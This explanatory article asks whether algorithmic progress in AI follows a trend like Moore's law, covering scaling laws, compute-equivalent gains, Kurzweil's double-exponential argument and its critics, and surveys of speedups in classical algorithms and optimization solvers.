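# Does algorithmic progress in AI follow a trend like Moore's law?

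## What algorithmic progress means and how it is compared with Moore's law

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the decline over time in the computation developers need to build a system of a given ability. Developers can improve a system by using more computation, which means buying more chips or running them for longer, or by finding methods that get more out of the same computation. If methods improve quickly and at a regular pace, forecasters can roughly predict when abilities that only the largest companies can afford today will become cheap.

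Algorithmic progress is usually compared with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Some writers think AI methods improve at a similarly steady exponential rate. Others think the rate keeps rising, which would make the growth "double exponential". Some researchers doubt that a steady trend exists.

### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

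A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the approximation 6 × N × D for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

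Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over a long text. A model that typically gives the right token a 1 in 10 chance has a loss of 2.3, and one that typically gives it a 1 in 5 chance has a loss of 1.6.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that connects the two. Ho and colleagues start from one that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

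L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists the DeepMind constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these, the small model above has a loss of about 2.58. Making both the model and the text ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to 2.13. Repeating that increase lowers it only to 1.91. Each further reduction takes far more compute than the last, which is why methods that save compute are so valuable.

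Developers usually train models in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict web pages, books and computer code. Post-training consists of later, often much cheaper stages that shape behavior and reasoning, such as teaching the model to follow instructions or use a web browser. Distillation is a shortcut in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In a 2026 newsletter for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the ability of the larger language model BERT with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. Running a finished model to get answers is called inference, and it is a separate cost.

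### The compute-equivalent gain

Improvements in AI are hard to compare when they are measured in different units. One technique might add ten points on a mathematics test, while another might lower the loss by 0.05. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed converting all improvements into training compute. If a model trained with compute C scores higher with an improvement, and would have needed training compute C′ to reach the same score without it, the improvement's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

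Gundlach and colleagues write the same idea as a function, f(C). If the old method reaches some result with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). Suppose the old method reaches a loss of 2.13 with 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, as in the example above, and a new one reaches it with 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The gain is 5. A developer can use the new method to reach the same loss with less compute, or can use the full 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and do as well as the old method would have done with 6 × 10²² FLOP. The 6 × 10²² FLOP is the effective compute, which is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain over a reference method. The formula gives a loss of about 2.04 for that amount.

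The multiplication is this simple only when f is the same at every scale. Some improvements save proportionally more in large training runs than in small ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also examines this possibility.

Effective compute combines hardware, spending and methods in one measure. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated how much more compute it would have taken to reach the abilities of 2018 by scaling up the methods of 2012, with more parameters and data, some tuning, and "nothing more clever than that". The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold over those years, and they estimated that better methods had made compute 25 times as effective, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. Moore's law accounts for only about a factor of 8 over six years.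 Nearly all of the rest of the 300,000-fold growth came from developers paying for more chips and learning to use many of them at once. Hernandez and Brown called this calculation more speculative than the rest of their paper, and it does apply a gain measured in image recognition to the whole field.

The measure has several limitations. It counts the compute used in training but not in inference. In one case that Davidson and colleagues review, a system generates 100 answers to each mathematics problem and a second model picks the best. This improves performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would, but makes each answer 200 times as expensive to produce. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) need not be as useful overall as five times the compute, because many improvements help with one kind of task, while extra pretraining tends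 to help with most. The measure also excludes gains from techniques such as FlashAttention, which makes training faster on chips without changing the number of operations.

### Which savings count

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" in a narrow and a broad sense. The narrow sense covers savings in training compute from better architectures (the layout of the model's calculations), better optimizers (the rules for adjusting parameters) and better training recipes. The broad sense covers every saving in training compute at a fixed level of ability, including savings from better data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses the broad sense, combining algorithms, data quality and training techniques in one total. If two laboratories use identical model designs, but one filters its training text carefully and so matches the other's scores with a third of the compute, that is a threefold gain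 in the broad sense and none in the narrow one. Ho prefers to call the broad total "software progress", because much of it may come from data and is hardly "algorithmic". Estimates also differ in which stages of training they cover. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate deliberately leaves out post-training, while later estimates capture part of it.

Algorithmic progress can also be divided into catch-up and frontier progress. In his December 2025 post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher defines catch-up progress as how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls. If the first model to pass some exam took 10²⁵ FLOP and another passes it a year later with 10²⁴, catch-up progress on that exam was tenfold that year. This kind of progress affects how soon many more people will be able to build what a few already have. Frontier progress is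 how much improved methods raise the best ability achievable with a given amount of compute, which affects how soon AI systems will do things that none can do yet.

Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because it requires only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's training compute. Researchers estimate this by training a family of small models with the old methods, fitting a scaling law to the results and extrapolating.

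There is no reason to expect algorithmic progress to be as fast for the leading developer as for those catching up. Distillation helps followers because they can train on the leader's outputs, and it also helps them to know that an ability is possible. Distillation does less for the leader. Ho points out that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets others reach the same ability with less compute, but it does not show anyone how to get a higher ability out of 10²⁵ FLOP. Effective compute is a misleading notion in that case.

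Catch-up figures can also miss progress, because they only measure reductions in compute after some system first reaches an ability. Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing method, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute. Nobody ran that experiment, so catch-up figures don't include the saving.

### What Moore's law describes

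Gordon Moore's original forecast was about the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest, which is narrower than its reputation suggests. Adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965), then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, put the cheapest number at 50, estimated that it was doubling every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. The forecast was based on only five data points, according to *1965*, a short account by the Computer History Museum. Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) found that the doubling had held and predicted that it would slow to once every two years by the end of the decade.

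Moore's law now usually refers to that slower rate, with transistors per chip doubling about every two years, or growing by a factor of 1.41 a year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives the rate as 35 percent a year, which is the same pace with continuous compounding.

Algorithmic progress does not include improvements in hardware, bigger budgets or longer training runs. Among the hardware trends, transistor counts are easy to confuse with the price of computation, which follows a separate trend. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025 after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The speed of AI hardware has risen more slowly, by 36 percent a year on Epoch AI's figures. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. The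 estimates cover different periods, but if a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year, bigger budgets and longer training runs would account for the remaining increase of roughly 2.7-fold a year.

Estimates of algorithmic progress are expressed either as a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to fall by half, or as a yearly factor, which is how many times less compute is needed after a year. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/h).

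| Halving time | Yearly factor | Compute still needed after one year | Total saving after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 | 71% | 32-fold |
| 16 months | 1.68 | 59% | 180-fold |
| 8 months | 2.83 | 35% | 33,000-fold |
| 2 months | 64 | 1.6% | 10¹⁸-fold |

The top row shows the pace of Moore's law. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, and Ho and colleagues found one of about 8 months for the pretraining of language models between 2012 and 2023. The two-month figure is rounded from a 57-fold yearly fall, the faster of Scher's two main estimates of catch-up progress since 2023. The last column shows why a rate this fast can only describe a short stretch. After a decade of halving every two months, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would shrink to about ten million operations, which a phone can do in a small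 fraction of a second.

### Four tests of a trend like Moore's law

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown raised the possibility of an "algorithmic Moore's Law" but left the question open. They expected it to be harder to establish than the original because it would have to track a moving frontier of problems rather than a single quantity, and because the problems that attract investment may be those where investment is already producing progress.

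Algorithmic progress could average more than a factor of 1.41 a year without following a trend like Moore's law. A single invention that cut training compute a thousandfold would average out to a doubling of efficiency every year for a decade, but it would not help predict progress in the eleventh year. For the comparison to be worth making, improvement should continue at a constant rate over a long period, come from many separate advances, and not merely result from growth in some other input.

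A constant rate appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with the same halving time throughout. Under double-exponential growth, the line would bend upward. The test for a constant rate should not be too strict, because Moore's law itself would fail a strict one. Mollick (2006) finds that the law's actual performance does not justify the praise for it as a stable measure, and Moore himself changed the doubling time after ten years. Still, Bloom and colleagues describe the growth rate of transistor density as remarkably steady for nearly half a century, so rough steadiness on that scale is a fair standard.

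At Moore's pace of one doubling every two years, half a century brings 25 doublings, or growth of more than thirty million-fold. A faster trend reaches the same number of doublings sooner, and a halving time of two months yields twelve in two years. But the number of years a trend has lasted also matters, because over decades old sources of improvement are exhausted and new ones have to replace them. A trend that has lasted two years has not yet had to continue through such a change.

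Moore's 1975 paper shows how growth can come from many separate advances and still depend heavily on one group of them. Moore split sixteen years of growth, about 65,000-fold in all, into three parts. Larger chips had contributed a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface. Counted in doublings, cleverness supplied roughly two-fifths of the total, more than either of the other sources. Moore predicted a slowdown because he thought cleverness was nearly exhausted, with at most another factor of four to come. The other two sources alone had produced a doubling about every 21 months, close to the two years he forecast. Gundlach and colleagues ask the equivalent question about AI, whether its methods improve along a smooth line or in rare large jumps with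 long quiet spells in between.

The condition about other inputs needs care because Moore's law depended heavily on the most obvious one, research. Bloom and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. They estimate that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, with productivity falling by 6.8 percent a year. Moore's forecast also became a target that the industry worked to meet. If progress in AI methods also requires an ever larger research effort, whether the trend continues will depend on how long that effort can keep growing.

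The comparison with Moore's law would be damaged more if growth in training compute caused the measured trend. The measured gain from a new training method can rise just because developers use it in larger runs, whereas ordering more chips does not increase the number of transistors on each chip. A trend that arose this way would stall if developers' budgets stopped growing, however many new ideas researchers had.

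## The double-exponential view and its critics

Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and inventor of speech and character recognition software, is the best-known advocate of the double-exponential view. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) argues that technology improves exponentially and that the exponential rate itself grows exponentially. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) uses this argument to predict a "singularity" around 2045, a change so fast and deep that it marks a break in human history. Nearly all his measurements are of hardware, so they leave open whether the argument also applies to algorithms.

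### How Kurzweil derives a double exponential

The argument starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use today's computers to design better ones. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to the book, expresses this in two equations, where V is the computing power a dollar buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time.

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

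If computing power is proportional to knowledge (W), and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, then dW/dt = c₁c₂W, where c₁ and c₂ are the two constants of proportionality. Knowledge then grows by the same percentage every year, which is ordinary exponential growth.

The second exponential comes from spending. People buy more computers as computers become more useful, and Kurzweil assumes that the resources N they devote to computation also grow exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to all the computation being done, which is N times V:

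dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

The percentage growth rate of W is no longer constant. It is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. The solution has one exponential inside another:

W = W₀ × exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t))

The 2001 essay makes the same assumptions but reaches the wrong solution. Its final formula is V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc×t))^(Cd×t), which equals Ca × Cb^(Cc×Cd×t²) because the exponents multiply. Under this formula, the growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas in a double exponential it rises by the same percentage. The error matters little, because the curve Kurzweil fitted to his data in the same essay is a true double exponential.

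Kurzweil calls his first equation conservative because inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. With slightly stronger feedback, where dW/dt is proportional to W² or any other power of W above 1, knowledge becomes infinite on a definite date. Kurzweil considers such equations in the appendix but rejects them, because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy and because he thinks the data match a double exponential. In a later exchange, *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he explains that by "singularity" he means an event horizon, beyond which it is hard to see, rather than a point of infinity.

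### Three growth curves in numbers

Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of 3 a year, close to the 2.8 that Ho and colleagues estimate for language models. If progress is exponential at a constant rate, the factor is still 3 a decade later. If the factor's logarithm doubles every three years, the factor is squared every three years, rising from 3 to 9 in year 3 and 81 in year 6. The last column below shows growth that reaches infinity in year 6, chosen so that the factor is also 9 in year 3.

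| Year | Constant exponential | Double exponential | Infinite in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 33 | 729 |
| 6 | 3 | 81 | infinite |
| 9 | 3 | 6,561 | – |

These are yearly factors at each moment. The total saving after six years is 729-fold at the constant rate and about 1.6 million-fold under the double exponential. After three years, it is 27-fold at the constant rate, 116-fold under the double exponential and 96-fold under the third curve. An observer with three years of rough data might notice that progress had sped up, but would have little chance of telling the double exponential from the third curve.

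Doubling times shrink under both hyperbolic and double-exponential growth, but they shrink faster under hyperbolic growth. When dW/dt is proportional to W², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Under a double exponential, the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and their sum has no upper limit.

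In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess objects to Kurzweil by supposing that progress doubles in fourteen years, then again in seven, and so on, and finds that the reasoning soon becomes absurd. Intervals that keep halving would indeed add up to 28 years, with infinite progress by about 2028. But Kurzweil's 2001 assumption, which Bess conflates with this one, is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that assumption, the first twenty years' worth of progress at the 2000 pace takes about 12.5 years, the next twenty 6.6 and the next 4.5. These intervals do not halve each time, and their total grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite.

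### What the data cover

Kurzweil plotted the speed of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, measured in instructions per second per $1,000 and adjusted for inflation. The line curved upward on his logarithmic chart. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

Moore's law covers only the last part of this history, the era of integrated circuits, which followed electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors. Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat, and that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next. The equations don't guarantee a successor, though, and Kurzweil concedes in his later *Response*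 that anyone who extends an exponential line has to check that the technologies to support it exist and will not run out.

The fitted curve is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. The growth rate itself doubles about every 57 years, a much gentler acceleration than the one in the table above. Kurzweil describes this rate as growing "slowly, but nonetheless exponentially".

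It is also much gentler than the acceleration behind Kurzweil's most famous number, his claim that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He assumes that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles ten times in a century adds up to about 15,000 years' worth. But he gets the doubling from the shrinking gaps between "paradigm shifts", from the first cells to the World Wide Web. Those gaps depend on which events he includes, so they are weaker evidence than the computing data.

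The acceleration is hard to see even in recent hardware figures. Kurzweil's curve, extended to 2023, has computation per dollar growing 2.1-fold a year, up from 1.8-fold in 2000. Epoch AI puts the growth for AI chips between 2023 and 2025 at 1.49-fold a year. The two measures differ somewhat, since Kurzweil counted general-purpose machines, but a double exponential predicts a higher rate than in 2000, and Epoch AI's figure is lower.

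Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, asked whether Kurzweil had picked points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil answered in *One Half an Argument* that the trends only become clearer as he adds more points. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), who had no stake in the curve, gave a better answer in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six data series that Koh and Magee had compiled. The series cover information storage, cable bandwidth and calculation speed, with a second series for each that takes cost into account. Five of the six reach back to the nineteenth century. To avoid tracking every product, Nagy and colleagues included only devices that beat everything before them.

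Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms of these data and concluded that all six trends were roughly exponential. Nagy and colleagues relaxed two assumptions in that method by allowing the trend to bend and by accounting for the fact that a series above its trend one year will probably be above it the next. They then compared a simple exponential with three alternatives: two exponentials joined at a break, Kurzweil's double exponential, and a power function that reaches infinity in finite time.

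The simple exponential failed in all six cases, and doubling times had shortened in every one. To compare the alternatives, Nagy and colleagues scored each curve with a standard criterion that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The broken exponential beat the power function on five of the six series, and the double exponential lost to the power function on four. But the gaps between the scores were too small to rank the curves, and the estimated dates for reaching infinity were too uncertain to use. The curves lie close together over the period with data but diverge widely afterward.

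These results support Kurzweil's claim that hardware progress sped up over a century, but they don't particularly support the double exponential. The broken exponential would mean that progress was steady, sped up once and has been steady since. The economist William Nordhaus, using his own measures of computer speed, found a major break around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues expected the broken curve to predict badly because another break could occur, but they also warned that any of their fits might not hold in the future. All six series describe devices, so a faster sorting method or a better way of training a network would not appear in them unless it changed the hardware.

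### What Kurzweil claims for software

Kurzweil calls computing capacity a necessary but not sufficient condition for human-level machine intelligence. He treats software separately, with much less data than he offers for hardware.

Kurzweil's main example in 2001 is speech recognition. A program that cost $5,000 in 1985 had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, needed three hours of training by the user and could not handle continuous speech. By 2000, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech. The improvement is large, but the comparison leaves out how much computation each program used. On his own curve, a dollar bought about 2,600 times as much computation in 2000 as in 1985, so the newer program could have been better largely because it ran on a better computer.

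Kurzweil did not measure double-exponential progress in algorithms, so citing him for it is a mistake. The closest he comes to a rate for software is in *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on the website Edge, where he estimates that the productivity of software development doubles about every six years and the price-performance of processors about every year. He bases the software estimate on his own companies, where three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people a year or longer 25 years earlier. Doubling every six years is growth of 12 percent a year, well below Moore's law, and it is an ordinary exponential. The estimate also measures programmers' labor, so it does not show whether the finished programs need less computation.

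Kurzweil expected software to lag behind hardware. He predicted that $1,000 of hardware would match the brain by 2020 and that the software would follow around 2030, with much of it coming from the study of the brain. AI Impacts, a research group that examines AI forecasts, reconstructs this part of the 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil argued that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, that databases of scans and models were doubling about as fast, and that researchers were quick to turn new data into working models. He concluded that they would understand the brain in time to meet the 2030 date.

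AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never compares the speed of algorithmic progress with that of hardware, or expresses it in years. He bases his date of 2045 on hardware alone. He projects that in that year $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which he estimates is the capacity of all living human brains together, and that a year's production of computers will have a billion times that capacity.

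### The objection that software does not keep pace

Lanier had made the opposite case in *One Half of a Manifesto*, published in September 2000. He thought that admirers of Moore's law confused more hardware with better software. As a program grows, old code that nobody dares to change comes to dominate it, and small changes break it. The parts of a system also improve at different speeds. In an indexing program that Lanier describes, hard disks grew faster than the connections to them, which became a bottleneck. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome such problems without new intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee. He left open whether programs are unwieldy because people write them badly or because software is inherently unwieldy.

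Kurzweil replied that brittleness is a property of explicitly programmed logic. In his own field, pattern recognition, engineers used neural networks and other self-organizing methods, which could become more complex without becoming more fragile in the same way. Kurzweil has turned out to be largely right. Developers of today's language models trained large networks on text instead of writing rules of grammar and reasoning by hand, and they made the models more capable mostly by training bigger networks on more text. Lanier's warning still applies to the ordinary software around the models. His point about unforeseen achievements has also held up, because training methods had to improve along the way.

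Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the 2045 date in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an October 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) outlines their argument. Allen and Greaves held that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these likely by 2045.

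Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". The closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more", as The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them. More detailed scans would not solve this. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight because it leaves out how the parts work together. The objection applies to the weak point in Kurzweil's case for software, where he infers understanding from the number of scans and models. Understanding could advance slowly even if the data doubled every year.

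Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. He answered the charge that software lags by citing a 43,000-fold gain from better algorithms on a linear programming problem. He answered the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design must be much simpler than its wiring, because the genome is too small to specify every connection. He had made the same argument in 2001, when he estimated that the genome holds about 100 million bytes of design information once redundancy is removed, roughly the size of Microsoft Word, while the brain has about a hundred trillion connections. On this argument, most of the variation that worried Allen and Greaves must come from repeated patterns and from learning.

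The genome argument limits how complicated the initial design can be, but people could still need a long time to find that design or work out what it does, because even a short program can be very hard to guess.

The complexity brake can also be written into Kurzweil's own equation. Suppose that knowledge becomes harder to add to as it accumulates, so that the same computation yields an increment smaller by a factor of W^b. Then, with k standing for the constants,

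dW/dt = k × e^(c₄t) × W^(1−b)

If b is zero, this is Kurzweil's equation and growth is double exponential. If b is above zero, growth eventually settles into an ordinary exponential, with W proportional to e^(c₄t/b). For example, with b = 0.5 and spending that rises 10 percent a year, knowledge ends up growing 21 percent a year. If b is below zero, W reaches infinity in finite time. A lasting double exponential therefore requires b to be exactly zero, although with a very small positive b, growth would accelerate for a long time before settling into an exponential.

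Chips provide a rough test of Kurzweil's equation, in which the percentage growth rate is proportional to the resources going in. An 18-fold increase in resources should make growth 18 times as fast, but the 18-fold rise in chip researchers that Bloom and colleagues estimated brought no such speed-up. The test is rough because it counts researchers rather than spending on computation, and because chip density is only one part of computing power. Even so, the result is consistent with a substantial brake on growth.

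Much of the disagreement is therefore empirical. AI Impacts takes the disputed claims to be mostly about rates of progress, which people could settle with comparable measures. One premise has already failed in practice, because developers have built very capable systems from scratch, without a detailed scientific understanding of the brain. Allen and Greaves considered that approach unpromising. Its success also counts against the route Kurzweil favored, though he had allowed for others.

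Kurzweil and Lanier largely agreed in 2000 and 2001 that software improves more slowly than hardware, but they were thinking of the work of writing and maintaining programs. Ho and colleagues instead estimated the computation needed to train a language model, and found a halving time of eight months, far shorter than Kurzweil's six-year doubling time. Programmers' productivity could have grown 12 percent a year while training methods improved many times faster. Neither Kurzweil nor his critics had a series of measurements that could show whether algorithmic progress was accelerating, which would now depend partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. The linear programming figure compares only two dates, so it gives an average rate but cannot show whether that rate was rising.

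## Surveys of ordinary algorithms and solvers

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress more precisely in ordinary computing than in AI. Problems such as sorting a list or planning a delivery route have exact answers, so researchers can count the steps an old method and a new one need to reach the same result. Better algorithms have sped up the solution of some of these problems far more than better chips have, but they have barely helped with many others.

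### A survey of 113 algorithm families

Sherry and Thompson (2021) carried out the broadest survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* They listed the problems that 57 textbooks from 11 fields of computer science treated as important, then searched more than 1,137 research papers for algorithms that solve them. They grouped the algorithms into 113 families, one for each problem. The family for comparison sorting, for example, has 18 algorithms.

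Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the family's worst-case complexity, which is how fast the number of steps grows with the input size, n, in the hardest case. Comparing every item in a list with every other, for example, takes about n² steps. They ignored constant factors, so a method that takes n²/2 steps also counts as n². They measured the gain by dividing the old number of steps by the new one. Going from n² to n log n cuts the number of steps by a factor of 100 when n is a thousand and about 50,000 when n is a million.

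The results therefore depend heavily on problem size. The hardware baseline is the average yearly improvement in processor speed from 1978 to 2017, as measured by a standard test.

| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Sherry and Thompson's main finding is that 30 to 43 percent of algorithm families improved as much as hardware or more on "moderate-sized problems", meaning those with a million to a billion items. The median family improved more than hardware only once problems reached about a trillion items.

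Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even at the largest problem size. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, because a better algorithm replaced exponential growth in the number of steps with polynomial growth. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) compares an exponential problem to guessing the combination of a lock. A thief could try every setting of four dials, but not of fifty. With n = 100, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰ of them, while one that takes n³ needs a million, a difference too large for better chips to make up.

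Ignoring constant factors could have exaggerated progress if newer algorithms had much larger ones. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the actual number of steps for 65 percent of the families, and the gains were nearly the same. Fast matrix multiplication is an exception, because its theoretically fastest algorithms have such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them.

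The survey leaves out algorithms that give approximate answers, which limits its relevance to AI because neural network training is approximate. The effect of problem size is more relevant, since an old invention saves more computation when users move from a million items to a billion, just as some AI training methods save more in larger runs.

### The claim that linear programming gained 43,000-fold

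The most quoted figure on algorithmic progress comes from a single problem in linear programming, a method for finding the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements when all the costs and limits are linear. A box in *Designing a Digital Future*, published in December 2010 by the US president's council of science advisers, is headed "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law" and describes a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. The advisers attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. Kurzweil cited the 43,000 in his 2011 reply to Allen.

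The advisers credited the example to Martin Grötschel, an optimization expert in Berlin. Grötschel seems to have got it from Robert Bixby, a founder of the solver makers CPLEX and Gurobi, whose slides Grötschel used in his lectures. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes a test with the same result, on a problem with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002, Bixby started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and it took 29.8 days to finish. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. The 82 years are therefore an extrapolation, which matches 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 to allow for the slower computers of 1988.

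The factor of 1,000 is reasonable. According to the National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), the arithmetic speed of microprocessors rose by 59 percent a year between 1988 and 2004, which comes to about 1,050-fold over fifteen years. The factor of 43,000 also seems right for this problem, but the problem was not typical. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Grace thinks it was very likely chosen to show a large speedup. A more general estimate by Bixby, reproduced in Borndörfer and Grötschel's *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)* (2012), is that algorithms improved 3,300-fold between 1988 and 2004 and machines 1,600-fold. On those figures, algorithms improved about twice as much as hardware, compared with 43 times as much in the famous example.

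*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reviews an earlier test in which 677 linear programs ran 2.3 times as fast on average in 2001 as in 1997, while those with more than 500,000 constraints ran over 20 times as fast. A single benchmark problem can prove that a gain of a certain size is possible, but someone who picks it after seeing the results can make progress look almost as fast as they like.

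The planning problem also shows why extrapolation is risky. Its solution time halved roughly every year from 1988 to 1997 and from 1997 to 2003, about twice as fast as Moore's law. But Bixby reported in 2017 that linear programming algorithms had progressed little since 2004.

### Old and new solvers on the same machine

Koch and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the best commercial solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern computer. For each problem, they recorded the fastest time from each generation of solvers. They tested linear programs and also mixed integer programs, which are much harder because some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. A solver typically ignores the whole-number rule at first. If the answer is 3.5 trucks, it splits the problem into one branch with at most 3 trucks and another with at least 4. The solver may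 have to split these branches again, producing millions of them.

The new solvers were about 9 times as fast as the old ones on linear programs and about 50 times as fast on mixed integer programs, counting only problems that both could solve within a day. Hardware became about 20 times as fast over the same period. Some of the software gain came from using eight processor cores at once, which Sherry and Thompson would not have counted.

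These averages leave out the most important change, which is that the new solvers can solve problems the old ones could not. Of 240 mixed integer problems in a standard collection, the old solvers failed on 149 even with 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for those. There is no good way to turn this into a speedup, because the figure depends on the time limit. If each unsolved problem is counted as if the old solver had finished just as time ran out, the average gain is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Koch and colleagues therefore report the 50-fold gain and the newly solvable problems separately.

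The choice of method affects the older figures for mixed integer programming even more. Bixby reports a 29,530-fold gain between the CPLEX versions of 1991 and 2007, calculated by compounding the speedups between successive versions. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the same two versions directly and found an average gain of 67.9-fold. The two figures differ by a factor of more than 400, although Lodi's is probably too low because the 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the problems within the time limit.

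| Problem type | Source | Period | Gain from algorithms | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one planning problem | Bixby | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 2.04 |
| Linear, general estimate | Borndörfer and Grötschel | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1.66 |
| Linear, same machine | Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 9 | 1.12 |
| Mixed integer, version by version | Bixby | 1991–2007 | 29,530 | 1.90 |
| Mixed integer, first against last | Lodi, cited by Koch and colleagues | 1991–2007 | 67.9 | 1.30 |
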